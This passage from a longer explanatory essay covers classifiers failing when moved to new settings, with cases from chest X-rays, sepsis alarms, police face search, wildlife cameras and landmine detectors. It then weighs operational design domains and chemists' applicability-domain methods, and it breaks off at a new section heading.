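Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and held back a fifth of the patients for testing. The network's AUC was 0.931 on the held-back X-rays from both sources combined, and 0.815 on 3,807 X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana that had supplied no training data.

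The network lost little if any of its skill in Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's held-back X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so it did about as well in Indiana as at either hospital where it had trained. It scored 0.931 only when the two hospitals' X-rays were mixed. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so knowing which hospital an X-ray came from allows a good guess at the diagnosis.

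The size of that advantage is easy to work out. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without. Take a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one and never looks at a lung. It wins whenever the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, and a tie counts as half a win, which gives an AUC of

$$\frac{1+0.91-0.20}{2}\approx 0.86$$

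Zech and colleagues tried this rule on their test set and got 0.861.

The researchers also trained a second network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of the 22,062 NIH test X-rays and 8,386 of the 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Covering the token would have done little to hide the hospital, because when the researchers divided each X-ray into 49 squares, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

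To test whether the pneumonia network was relying on this, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at the NIH | AUC on the two hospitals together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
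| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from did not help predict pneumonia, the gap between the network's scores at the training hospitals and in Indiana almost disappeared. As the hospital became more predictive, the network scored higher at the training hospitals and generally lower in Indiana. This is stronger evidence of a spurious cue than most studies can offer, because the researchers themselves changed how useful the cue was. However, only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise. The 0.641 could plausibly be anything from 0.55 to 0.73.

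Differences in labelling also caused some concept shift. Software assigned Mount Sinai's labels from the radiologists' written reports, and counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two sites' labels were stricter, so the same X-ray could count as pneumonia in New York but not in Indiana. Zech and colleagues think this accounts for part of Mount Sinai's 34% pneumonia rate. They attribute the rest to sicker patients, many of them too unstable to leave the ward for an X-ray.

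Keeping a classifier inside one hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

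### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Unlike that network, which nobody used to treat patients, the Epic Sepsis Model was running in hundreds of US hospitals before outsiders had published much about it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software more than half of US hospitals use, built the model on over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation.

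*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Michigan's AUC falls within the range found in outside tests of the model, which runs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

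Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined the onset of sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical use. This is another case of concept shift, because the model had learned to predict something other than what the hospital wanted predicted. The model also counted antibiotics among its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so this input can raise a model's score without giving the doctor any new information.

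Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the systems, they set the alarm threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

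| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alarm threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86, so this time the developer's figures held up at three of the four systems and very nearly at the fourth. The first version, run silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But all four systems had tuned the new version to their own records before switching it on, so the study provides little evidence of how it would perform if a hospital installed it without tuning it. The study also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan,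 these patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases.

The alarm was less precise at Michigan than at MetroHealth because it went off for 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis and only 4% of MetroHealth's. Differences in how common sepsis is do not explain the table. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan, which would have made the alarm more precise there if its error rates had been the same in both places. A likely reason for the extra false alarms is that Michigan's patients were sicker to begin with. Their median encounter lasted most of a day, compared with about five hours at MetroHealth, and a very ill patient without sepsis is harder to tell from one with it.

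The thresholds matter more to a hospital than the AUCs do. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of the cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold would miss more patients than it expected, and it could not tell this from the AUC.

### One threshold for every face

Police in the United Kingdom have had the same problem across groups of people rather than hospitals. They search the Police National Database for faces that resemble a suspect's. The software scores each pair of photographs for similarity and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. The official test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets and a reference set of about 180,000 custody pictures.

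In 3,914 of the searches the person was not in the reference set, so any match was false. With the threshold at 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The rate for white people must be based on very few errors, because 0.04% of all 3,914 searches is fewer than two. The exact ratio between the groups is therefore uncertain, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error.

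A shortage of Black and Asian faces in the developer's training photographs could produce such a gap, but the error rates aren't enough to tell whether it did. The make-up of the reference set probably isn't the cause, because the set held about 30,000 pictures for each combination of sex and ethnic group.

At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found the right person in only 91.9% of the searches where there was one to find, compared with 99.9% with no threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs also raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024, then reversed this a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

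That is a much larger loss than one would expect from the laboratory's figures. Some of the lost matches were presumably false, but nobody has published how many. The laboratory's photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed, while police often have only a still from a security camera, and the laboratory warns that poorer pictures can shift the scores. The national database is also far larger, with more than 19 million custody photographs, which gives every search more chances of a false match. The laboratory's test may therefore not be valid for some ordinary police work.

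### Familiar animals in front of new cameras

In March 2026, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, two biologists at the University of Exeter, warned of a "transferability crisis" in the use of image classifiers. Their paper, *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, reports no new experiment. Its most striking figure, a fall in accuracy from about 97% to about 36%, comes from *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* (Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues, 2020).

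Tabak and colleagues trained a network to recognise 58 species or groups of species in pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. They used nearly 3 million pictures from 18 studies in ten US states, which is about as varied a training set as anyone in the field had at the time. On a random tenth of the pictures that they had held back, the network was 96.8% accurate. They then tried it on four collections from elsewhere in North America:

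| Collection | Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan, Canada | 5,200 | 91.3% |
| Caltech Camera Traps, US | 218,147 | 56.2% |
| ENA24, US | 5,285 | 50.7% |
| Missouri, US | 5,008 | 36.3% |

The four results ranged from 36% to 91%. The national border made less difference than one might guess, but the Saskatchewan pictures came from the study's own collaborators, who may have set up their cameras much as the others did.

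Tabak and colleagues blame the backgrounds. The label "raccoon" still means the same thing in Missouri, so this is covariate shift, but a network that processes the whole picture can learn to associate a species with the clearing where a particular camera stood. As in the tank story, the held-back pictures would not reveal this, because they came from the same clearings. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy on the outside collections rose as the researchers added more studies to the training data.

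A second network, which only detected whether a picture contained an animal, did much better. It was 97.3% accurate on pictures from the region where it was trained and between 90.6% and 94.1% accurate in South Africa, Tanzania and New Zealand, where many of the animals were species absent from its training data. The two networks were tested on different collections, so the comparison is rough. Still, a network that filters out empty pictures can be usable on other continents, even though one that identifies species may not be usable in the next state.

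Identifying species poses another problem, which none of the three kinds of shift covers. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a 2026 study of species identification in Colombia, points out that if an animal isn't on the classifier's list of labels, the classifier may give it the name of whatever it most resembles. In a survey to find out which species live somewhere, the unlisted species may be the ones biologists most want to find.

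### Missiles and mines

The most quoted military case is also the one with the least evidence. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, in remarks reported by the news site Defense One in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had worked with a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate was 90%.

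This too looks like covariate shift, since a missile seen from above is still a missile, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. Simpson gave no sample size, and the article doesn't quantify the program's performance before the change. Military Times wrote in 2026 of 25% accuracy "in real conditions", but the original report describes only a test.

The data on landmine detectors are much better. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors on pictures taken in Italy of two types of small landmine (all inert or replicas) on grass and gravel. They tested each detector on 3,743 other pictures from Italy and 4,436 from the United States. Their main score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the mines and flags fewer other things.

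All 35 detectors did worse on the American pictures than on the Italian ones, and their ranking changed greatly. YOLOv12-S, a small and fast detector, came first on the Italian pictures, but its score fell from 0.908 to 0.470 on the American ones, where it came 15th. RF-DETR-L had come 18th in Italy, but its score fell only from 0.880 to 0.799, which put it first in the United States. A mine-clearance team that chose by the Italian scores would have picked a detector that found 40% of the American mines, when another of the 35 found 68%.

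It is unclear why some detectors held up. Larger versions of the same design did not reliably do better. The American pictures differ from the Italian ones in terrain, vegetation, slope and camera angle, and in the size and colour of the mines, so the researchers could not tell which of these differences hurt performance.

Lekhak and colleagues found that earlier results had exaggerated the drop in accuracy between countries. In the first release of the data, the labels for the American pictures had the names of the two mines swapped. Five detectors trained and tested on that release averaged 69% on the Italian test pictures and 10% on the American ones. When Lekhak and colleagues swapped the names back and rescored the same predictions, the American average rose to 35%, so the labelling error accounted for about 25 of the 59 points apparently lost. Retraining on fully corrected labels raised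 the American average to 43%, still less than half of the 88% that the same designs scored on the Italian pictures.

The kind of error also matters. In the American pictures, 98% of the alarms from D-FINE-X, one of the larger detectors, were correct, but it found only 36% of the mines. Someone who checked only its alarms would find almost no errors, because the mines it missed triggered no alarm.

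Sound recordings can also carry traces of the equipment used to make them. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) trained networks to detect small drones by sound, using recordings from field tests away from the fighting, and tested them on recordings from combat zones in Ukraine. A standard network could identify, almost without error, which of two types of microphone had recorded a stretch of background noise, much as the X-ray network could identify the hospital.

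### Friendly tanks and a friendly aircraft

The closest real counterpart to the turret's mistake was a human error. At a recent exercise in Germany, a Czech unit with Soviet-designed T-72 tanks fought alongside US troops against a force that also had T-72s. Melfi and David's *Is That T-72 Friendly?*, published in a US Army bulletin, reports that US observers and helicopter crews repeatedly targeted the Czech tanks. They had learned that Soviet-designed vehicles are hostile, which was no longer true in this alliance. This is a plain case of concept shift, and recognising T-72s more accurately would not have prevented it. The AI tools that units tried at the same training centre could only distinguish tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, so they could not have told the Czech tanks from the opposing force's either.

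On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado by mistake as it returned from a mission over Iraq, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot used fixed criteria, not rules learned from examples, so the case shows that a system can misjudge a setting even if it was never trained on data. The criteria were only part of the cause. The inquiry found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment, according to Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025).

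### Confident errors, found late

The recogniser's confidence worried Simpson more than its accuracy. An officer who trusted its 90% confidence would expect ten mistakes in a hundred and get 75. Katie Murray, one of the Exeter biologists, makes the same complaint in the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, saying that wildlife classifiers can perform badly and still appear highly confident.

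There are fewer measurements of how a classifier's confidence holds up after a move than there are anecdotes. Simpson's figures were spoken estimates, and Murray gave none. Zech and colleagues compared the risk their networks predicted with the actual rate of pneumonia. A slope of 1 means the two rise at the same rate. For the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, the slope was 0.047, so large differences in predicted risk went with tiny differences in real risk. For the network trained at the NIH and tested at Mount Sinai, it was 10.4, so the differences in predicted risk were far too small. Confidence can therefore be too high or too low after a move. Much of the error in this case came from the different rates of pneumonia, which an engineer could correct for.

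People were often slow to discover the problems. Police forces have had the face search since 2014. Home Office tests in 2022, after an update, found more false matches among women than men, but police chiefs learned of the wider bias only in 2024. The public did not learn of it until late 2025. Neither, apparently, did the data regulator, which complained that nobody had told it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Police run an estimated 25,000 of these searches a month. Hospitals had used Epic's first sepsis model for about three years when the Michigan results appeared. In August 2025 more than a hundred organisations were still using it, though its replacement had been out since 2022.

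These cases don't show how often classifiers fail when they are moved. Failures are easier to publish and quote than uneventful transfers, and the 36% from Missouri has been quoted much more widely than the 91% from Saskatchewan. Even the X-ray study found a significant fall in only three of its five comparisons. But failures can also be underreported, because someone has to notice them first. Wong and colleagues observe that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

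## Should a model's domain be fixed before it is used?

Epic's second sepsis alarm needed a different threshold at each hospital to catch the same share of cases, so "it catches 60% of cases" means little unless the hospital and threshold are also given. Safety engineers and chemists think every performance figure depends on conditions like these, so they want the maker to specify a model's domain, meaning the conditions under which its figures hold, before anyone uses it. They regard a model used outside its domain as untested.

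Those who want the domain fixed first argue that a test figure, like the turret's precision, may depend as much on the mix of cases as on the classifier. If the maker names no conditions, nobody can refute the figure, because the maker can blame the setting for every failure. Once the conditions are in writing, testers know what to test and users know when to stop using the classifier. Engineers already treat ordinary equipment this way. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP safety conference, Ryan and McDermid give the example of a physical component built for a certain temperature range, with a simple sensor to show when the temperature leaves it. Ryan and McDermid doubt that this works as well for neural networks, but they agree that every argument for a system's safety should describe where people will use the system.

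### How engineers list the conditions

The operational design domain comes from the car industry. SAE International's standard J3016 defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" is designed to function. These can include weather, places, times of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) sets out a hierarchy for describing these conditions. It separates fixed features, such as road types, junctions and signs, from changing ones, such as weather, light and other traffic.

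A list for the outpost's turret might look like this:

| Condition | Stated limit | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Full daylight | Light sensor |
| Distance to the person | 20 to 200 metres | Rangefinder |
| Camera | Original model, clean lens, no vibration | Daily inspection |
| Harmless people who carry rifles | At most 5% | An officer who knows the district |
| Hostile share of passers-by | About half | Patrol reports |
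| Friendly and hostile forces | The army's list of a given date | Headquarters |

The move to the valley breaks the fifth condition, the armed herders break the fourth, and the militia that changes sides breaks the sixth. A sensor can check only the first two.

For aircraft, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) asks for two lists of operating conditions in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The operational domain covers the whole system, and the operational design domain covers only the part that uses machine learning. The second list is more detailed and can include the brightness and contrast of a camera's pictures, or the blur that vibration causes. Its ranges can also be narrower. If a network performs well enough only in good weather, its developers can limit it to good weather while the aircraft still flies in worse conditions. The permitted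 range of one condition may depend on the value of another, and specialists should review the ranges and these dependencies.

EASA began turning its guidance into rules in November 2025, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds only limited guidance from EASA on how to derive the network's domain from assumptions about the whole system, so developers still have to work out much of the method themselves.

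The designers also have to decide what happens at the edge of the domain. In SAE's scheme, a level 3 car drives itself only while a person is ready to take over, and it alerts that person when it is about to leave its domain. A level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe stop without relying on anyone. EASA's guidance covers systems that advise a person or that a person can override, so somebody can always take over. EASA also wants developers to plan from the start how the system will monitor its domain, detect unfamiliar inputs and record data, whereas ISO's 2022 draft left monitoring out. Ordinary sensors can do some of this monitoring, but detecting an unfamiliar picture requires a monitor that examines the network's inputs as they arrive.

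A turret that reached the edge of its domain could stop labelling people and call a soldier, but this default is safe only if a soldier is there and has time to look.

### Whether the data cover the list

Listing a condition in the domain's description does not show that the model works in it. EASA therefore wants evidence that the data are complete, meaning they include the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative, meaning each condition is about as common in the data as the description says it should be.

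In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) checked completeness for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided three of its inputs into bands: 100 for the difference in altitude, 32 for the pilot's own rate of climb or descent, and 60 for the seconds left until the two aircraft are closest. This makes 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 boxes. Their 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations fell into only 6,455 of the boxes, or 3.4%.

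Many of the empty boxes don't matter, because no collision can follow from them. The aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet a minute, about 53 feet a second, and the team counts anything within 100 feet as a near collision. With t seconds left, the danger is therefore limited to altitude differences of up to

$$h_{\max}(t)\approx 100+53\,t\ \text{feet}$$

With ten seconds left, this is about 630 feet, so the team dropped every box with a larger difference at that time. They also dropped the boxes in which the aircraft were already moving apart. This left 76,416 boxes, of which the data covered 2,001, or 2.6%. More than two-thirds of the boxes the data had covered were among those the team dropped.

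Nobody had designed the earlier simulations for coverage, so the low figure is not a criticism of them. It does show that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its completeness. The check also lists the empty boxes, which engineers can turn into new simulations. But a box counts as covered once it contains a single scenario, even if the system gave the wrong advice there, so Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

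For representativeness, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, recommend the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If Pᵢ is the share of cases that should fall under condition i and Qᵢ is the share that does so in the data, the divergence is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

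The divergence is zero when the shares match. At the outpost, one person in six came at dusk. For a valley where half come at dusk, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.833) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.167), which is 0.29. The team suggests treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. A value of 0.29 counts as "moderate", for which they recommend collecting more data of the missing kind. Yet in the earlier example, this change in the mix raised the turret's error rate from 5% to 11%. The divergence measures how far the mix is off but doesn't account for how much harder dusk is for the classifier. The team offers its bands only as guidance, because EASA sets no numerical limits.

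They rejected the more familiar chi-squared test because it doesn't suit large data sets. If half the recordings should be at dusk and 50.5% are, a set of 10,000 passes the test but a set of a million fails, although the mismatch is equally trivial in both.

A two-year research project for EASA tested many such methods on speech, images and collision avoidance. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) concluded that none is enough alone and that all need careful interpretation by experts. The case for a fixed domain is therefore most convincing for systems like VerticalCAS, which has only five inputs. Four are physical quantities with known limits, and the fifth is the system's previous advice, which can take nine values. Even for this system, using all five inputs would have required 55 million boxes. A picture with a million pixels would have too many boxes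 to count, so engineers have to describe pictures in words such as "fog" and "dusk".

### The chemists' applicability domain

Chemists have reached a similar position on models that predict a substance's properties, such as its toxicity, from its molecular structure. These models, called QSARs (quantitative structure–activity relationships), can make an experiment unnecessary. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed on principles for judging whether a QSAR is good enough for regulators to use. The third is that a QSAR should have a defined applicability domain because, the OECD explains, these models simplify and can make reliable predictions only for some kinds of structure, property and mechanism. Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, first published in 2023, regulators also check individual predictions, including whether the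 substance lies inside the model's domain.

An engineer usually specifies the domain before collecting data, while a chemist usually calculates it afterwards from the training data. The simplest calculation is the bounding box, which accepts a substance if each of its features lies between the lowest and highest values for that feature in the training data. This method can accept a substance whose features are each within range but occur in a combination that the training data does not contain.

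Suppose the turret's engineers have ten recordings, with the air temperature and the number of layers of clothing each person wore:

| Temperature | Layers worn by the two people recorded |
|---|---|
| 0 °C | 5 and 4 |
| 10 °C | 5 and 4 |
| 20 °C | 3 and 3 |
| 30 °C | 2 and 1 |
| 40 °C | 2 and 1 |

Suppose someone arrives wearing five layers of clothing at 40 °C. This person falls inside the bounding box because the number of layers and the temperature are each within range, but nobody in the recordings wore heavy clothes in the heat.

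Leverage, a measure from linear regression, does flag the case. Let X be the table of training data, with a row for each recording and a column for each feature, plus a column of ones for the intercept. Let x be the new case in the same form. Its leverage is

$$h=x^{\mathsf T}(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}x$$

The matrix XᵀX records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Its inverse gives a departure from the average more weight in directions where the training data hardly vary. If a is the temperature's distance from 20 °C in tens of degrees and b is the number of layers minus three, the formula for these ten recordings becomes

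$$h=\frac{1}{10}+\frac{20a^2+36ab+20b^2}{76}$$

For a person with five layers at 40 °C, a and b are both 2, and h is 4.1. For a person with one layer at 40 °C, b is −2, which makes the middle term negative, and h is only 0.31. Both people are equally far from the average on each feature taken separately.

The average leverage of the training data is p/n, where p is the number of columns and n the number of rows. Chemists usually set the warning value at three times that, 3p/n, which is 0.9 here. The leverage of the person in five layers is far above this value, while no recording in the table exceeds 0.47. Some papers write the warning value as 3(p + 1)/n because their p doesn't count the intercept. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, a study of long-lasting industrial chemicals, uses this form and combines leverage with the bounding box.

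Leverage has a flaw too, because it measures distance from the average, and there may be no data near the average. If the outpost had recorded people only in midwinter and midsummer, a mild spring day would get the lowest leverage even though the training data included no such day. Measuring the distance to the nearest few training points avoids this, but someone has to decide how many points to use and how to measure distance. The convex hull, which is the tightest boundary around the data with no inward dents, does not help, because if the data form a ring, the hull includes the empty middle.

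### How well density separates good predictions from bad

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, used kernel density estimation instead. This places a small hump on every training point and adds the humps together, so the total is high where training points are crowded and falls to zero far from all of them. If f(x) is that total, their dissimilarity score is

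$$d(x)=1-\frac{f(x)}{\max_i f(x_i)}$$

where the maximum is taken over the training points. A score of 0 means that the new case lies where the training data are densest, and 1 means that no training point is near. The user accepts predictions below a chosen threshold.

There is no agreed test of whether a case is inside a domain, so the team tried several. One was whether the score matched chemical common sense. Steels should fall inside the domain of a model trained on steels, and copper alloys should fall outside it. The score accepted 98% of the materials that belonged and virtually none that did not. It did less well with a model trained on iron-based superconductors, where only 58% of the accepted materials belonged.

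Another test checked whether each prediction beat a naive guess, the average of all the measured values. Across 20 combinations of data and model, the team reports that the score usually separated good predictions from bad ones well, but their headline measure overstates how well. In 7 of the 20 cases, the threshold that maximised the measure accepted essentially every prediction. In one of these, 74% of the predictions were good, so accepting all of them was enough to reach 0.85 out of 1 on the measure. When compared across all possible thresholds, the score beat the baseline in all 20 cases, so it is informative, but sometimes only slightly.

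Results were much better for groups of predictions with similar scores. The groups with large average errors separated perfectly from the others in 16 of the 20 cases, although the team warns that choosing the threshold on the same groups may have inflated the result. In the test of whether the model's uncertainty estimates could be trusted, separation was perfect in 9 of 20 cases. Density is therefore better at identifying risky regions than individual wrong predictions, but the safety of a person in front of the turret depends on an individual prediction.

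All these models predicted a number from a table of features, so the results may not carry over to images. Schultz and colleagues list a very large number of features as a case in which density may fail. The Pistoia Alliance's *How should the applicability domain of the model be expressed?* explains that chemists often describe a molecule by hundreds or thousands of features, only a few of which help to predict anything, so a distance over all of them may measure mostly irrelevant differences. The same would be true of two photographs compared pixel by pixel.

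Aviation engineers have started to use the chemists' methods. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) defined the domain in terms of data in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) built one automatically in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, by placing hump-shaped functions on recorded states of a collision-avoidance system. They then tested it on points from a region they had excluded. A convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of those points, while their method wrongly accepted 4.2%. When they also supplied examples from the excluded region, their method's error fell to 0.55%. But they warn that such a domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe, so it will include an unsafe condition if that condition was common in the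 recordings.

### The written domain and the learned one

Ryan and McDermid object that a domain described in human words may not match the one the network has learned, because people divide the world into roads, weather and pedestrians, while a network receives arrays of numbers. They give the example of a picture of street art that a widely used detector labelled as a bus. Another example is the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a self-driving test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle. Its software kept reclassifying her and lost track of her path. Engineers who add fog to the list of conditions because fog is hard for people may be guarding against the wrong thing. Ryan and McDermid think that relying too much on such lists creates false confidence, and that more training data can at best "plug a few more holes".

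Two examples can't show how common the mismatch is, but the X-ray study gives good reason to take it seriously. A doctor would have described that network's domain as something like "adult chest X-rays" and would not have thought to mention the details that revealed which hospital an X-ray came from.

Ryan and McDermid would examine the network to find out where it works, then design safeguards around the gaps. They admit they don't know how feasible this is. Chemists have done a simple version of this. In *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*, Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020) compared three models that predict how stable an oxide is. The three had nearly the same average error, and all seemed too inaccurate to be useful. The team then searched for simple conditions, such as limits on the lengths and angles of a crystal's repeating unit,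 under which each model's error was lower, favouring conditions that covered many materials and reduced the error a lot. The three models had different domains. Within its domain, the best model's average error was half its overall average, and the share of its errors that were too large for the purpose fell from 12.8% to 1.7%.

This answers part of the objection. A chemist can read the conditions, but the model's measured errors determined them. It also shows a weakness in density methods, since a map of the training data ranks new materials in the same order whichever model uses it. A domain is therefore specific to a model, and retraining may change it, as Ryan and McDermid point out. The search can't reveal how a model behaves in conditions from which there are no labelled results.

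### Conditions missing from the list

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that engineers usually choose machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating conditions. If they could list everything that distinguishes a foe from a friend, they might not need a classifier. So it seems odd to ask them for a complete list of conditions when they used examples because they didn't have one.

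Defenders of fixing the domain first can reply that describing a domain takes less detail than describing the task. Someone can state that a turret is for daylight use without being able to define an enemy. Defenders can also list the permitted conditions and treat anything unlisted as outside the domain. But this works only for conditions somebody has thought of. If nobody at the outpost had ever seen an armed herder, the list wouldn't mention herders, and the valley would appear to be inside the domain.

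Calculated domains can catch some changes that nobody expected, because leverage and density respond to any unusual value of a recorded feature. But both formulas depend only on the input x. They can detect some covariate shift, but they can miss concept shift, such as the militia changing sides, and label shift, such as enemies becoming rare, because the pictures still look familiar. The written list is better for those shifts because it can include facts that no camera records, such as the date of the last change of alliances, though someone has to keep those facts up to date.

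### An enemy who knows the limits

Unlike weather or molecules, an enemy may react to a published list of limits. If the turret's domain is full daylight, attackers can come at dusk or make smoke. Even if the turret then hands over to a soldier as intended, the attackers have chosen when to switch it off. The army can plan for this by keeping enough soldiers ready, but that removes some of the reason for having an automated turret.

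Disguise is harder to deal with, because disguised enemies can stay inside the domain. Of the 10,000 people who come to the outpost, 5,000 carry no rifle, and 4,750 of those are harmless. Enemies who leave their rifles behind or hide them look like the most ordinary visitors in the recordings. Leverage and density would both accept them, and the rifle rule, which used to miss 5% of enemies, would miss all of these. The written list could require that "enemies carry rifles as often as before", but the army would learn only after an attack that this was no longer true. A fixed domain therefore offers much less protection against someone who studies the classifier and stays inside its limits than against a change of setting.

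Keeping the limits secret would make them harder to exploit, but the officer who decides where to put the turret needs them.

### The cost of a narrow domain

A strict domain also rejects many cases the model would have handled well. In one of their data sets, Schultz and colleagues found a threshold at which 95% of the accepted materials were chemically suitable, but it accepted only 20% of the suitable materials. Christensen and colleagues' domain for aircraft almost never accepted a state from outside the true one, but it accepted only 59% of the test points inside the true domain for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. The recorded flights did not cover the rest of the true domain. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, an older study of methods for chemicals, found that density and convex hull methods excluded the most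 compounds, which limited the use of the models.

The usual reply is that the threshold should depend on the stakes. A chemist choosing which of a thousand compounds to test first can accept a loose domain, because a bad prediction wastes one experiment, but a turret that fires needs a strict one. Christensen and colleagues add that a score that falls gradually allows for warning zones, where a system can become more cautious before it reaches the limit. Developers can also widen a domain by collecting data where it is thin, and for VerticalCAS they can start with the list of empty boxes.

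People are still tempted to go further than the data allow, because they most want predictions for the cases nobody has measured, and these are often the least familiar. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models to Predict Thyroid Hormone* disruption found that 32 models, about 37% of those it examined, had no explicitly defined domain, two decades after the OECD countries had agreed to ask for one. In one of the studies it singles out, researchers trained two models on 22 PCBs, a family of 209 industrial pollutants, and then used them on the rest.

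## Can better training make a classifier carry over?

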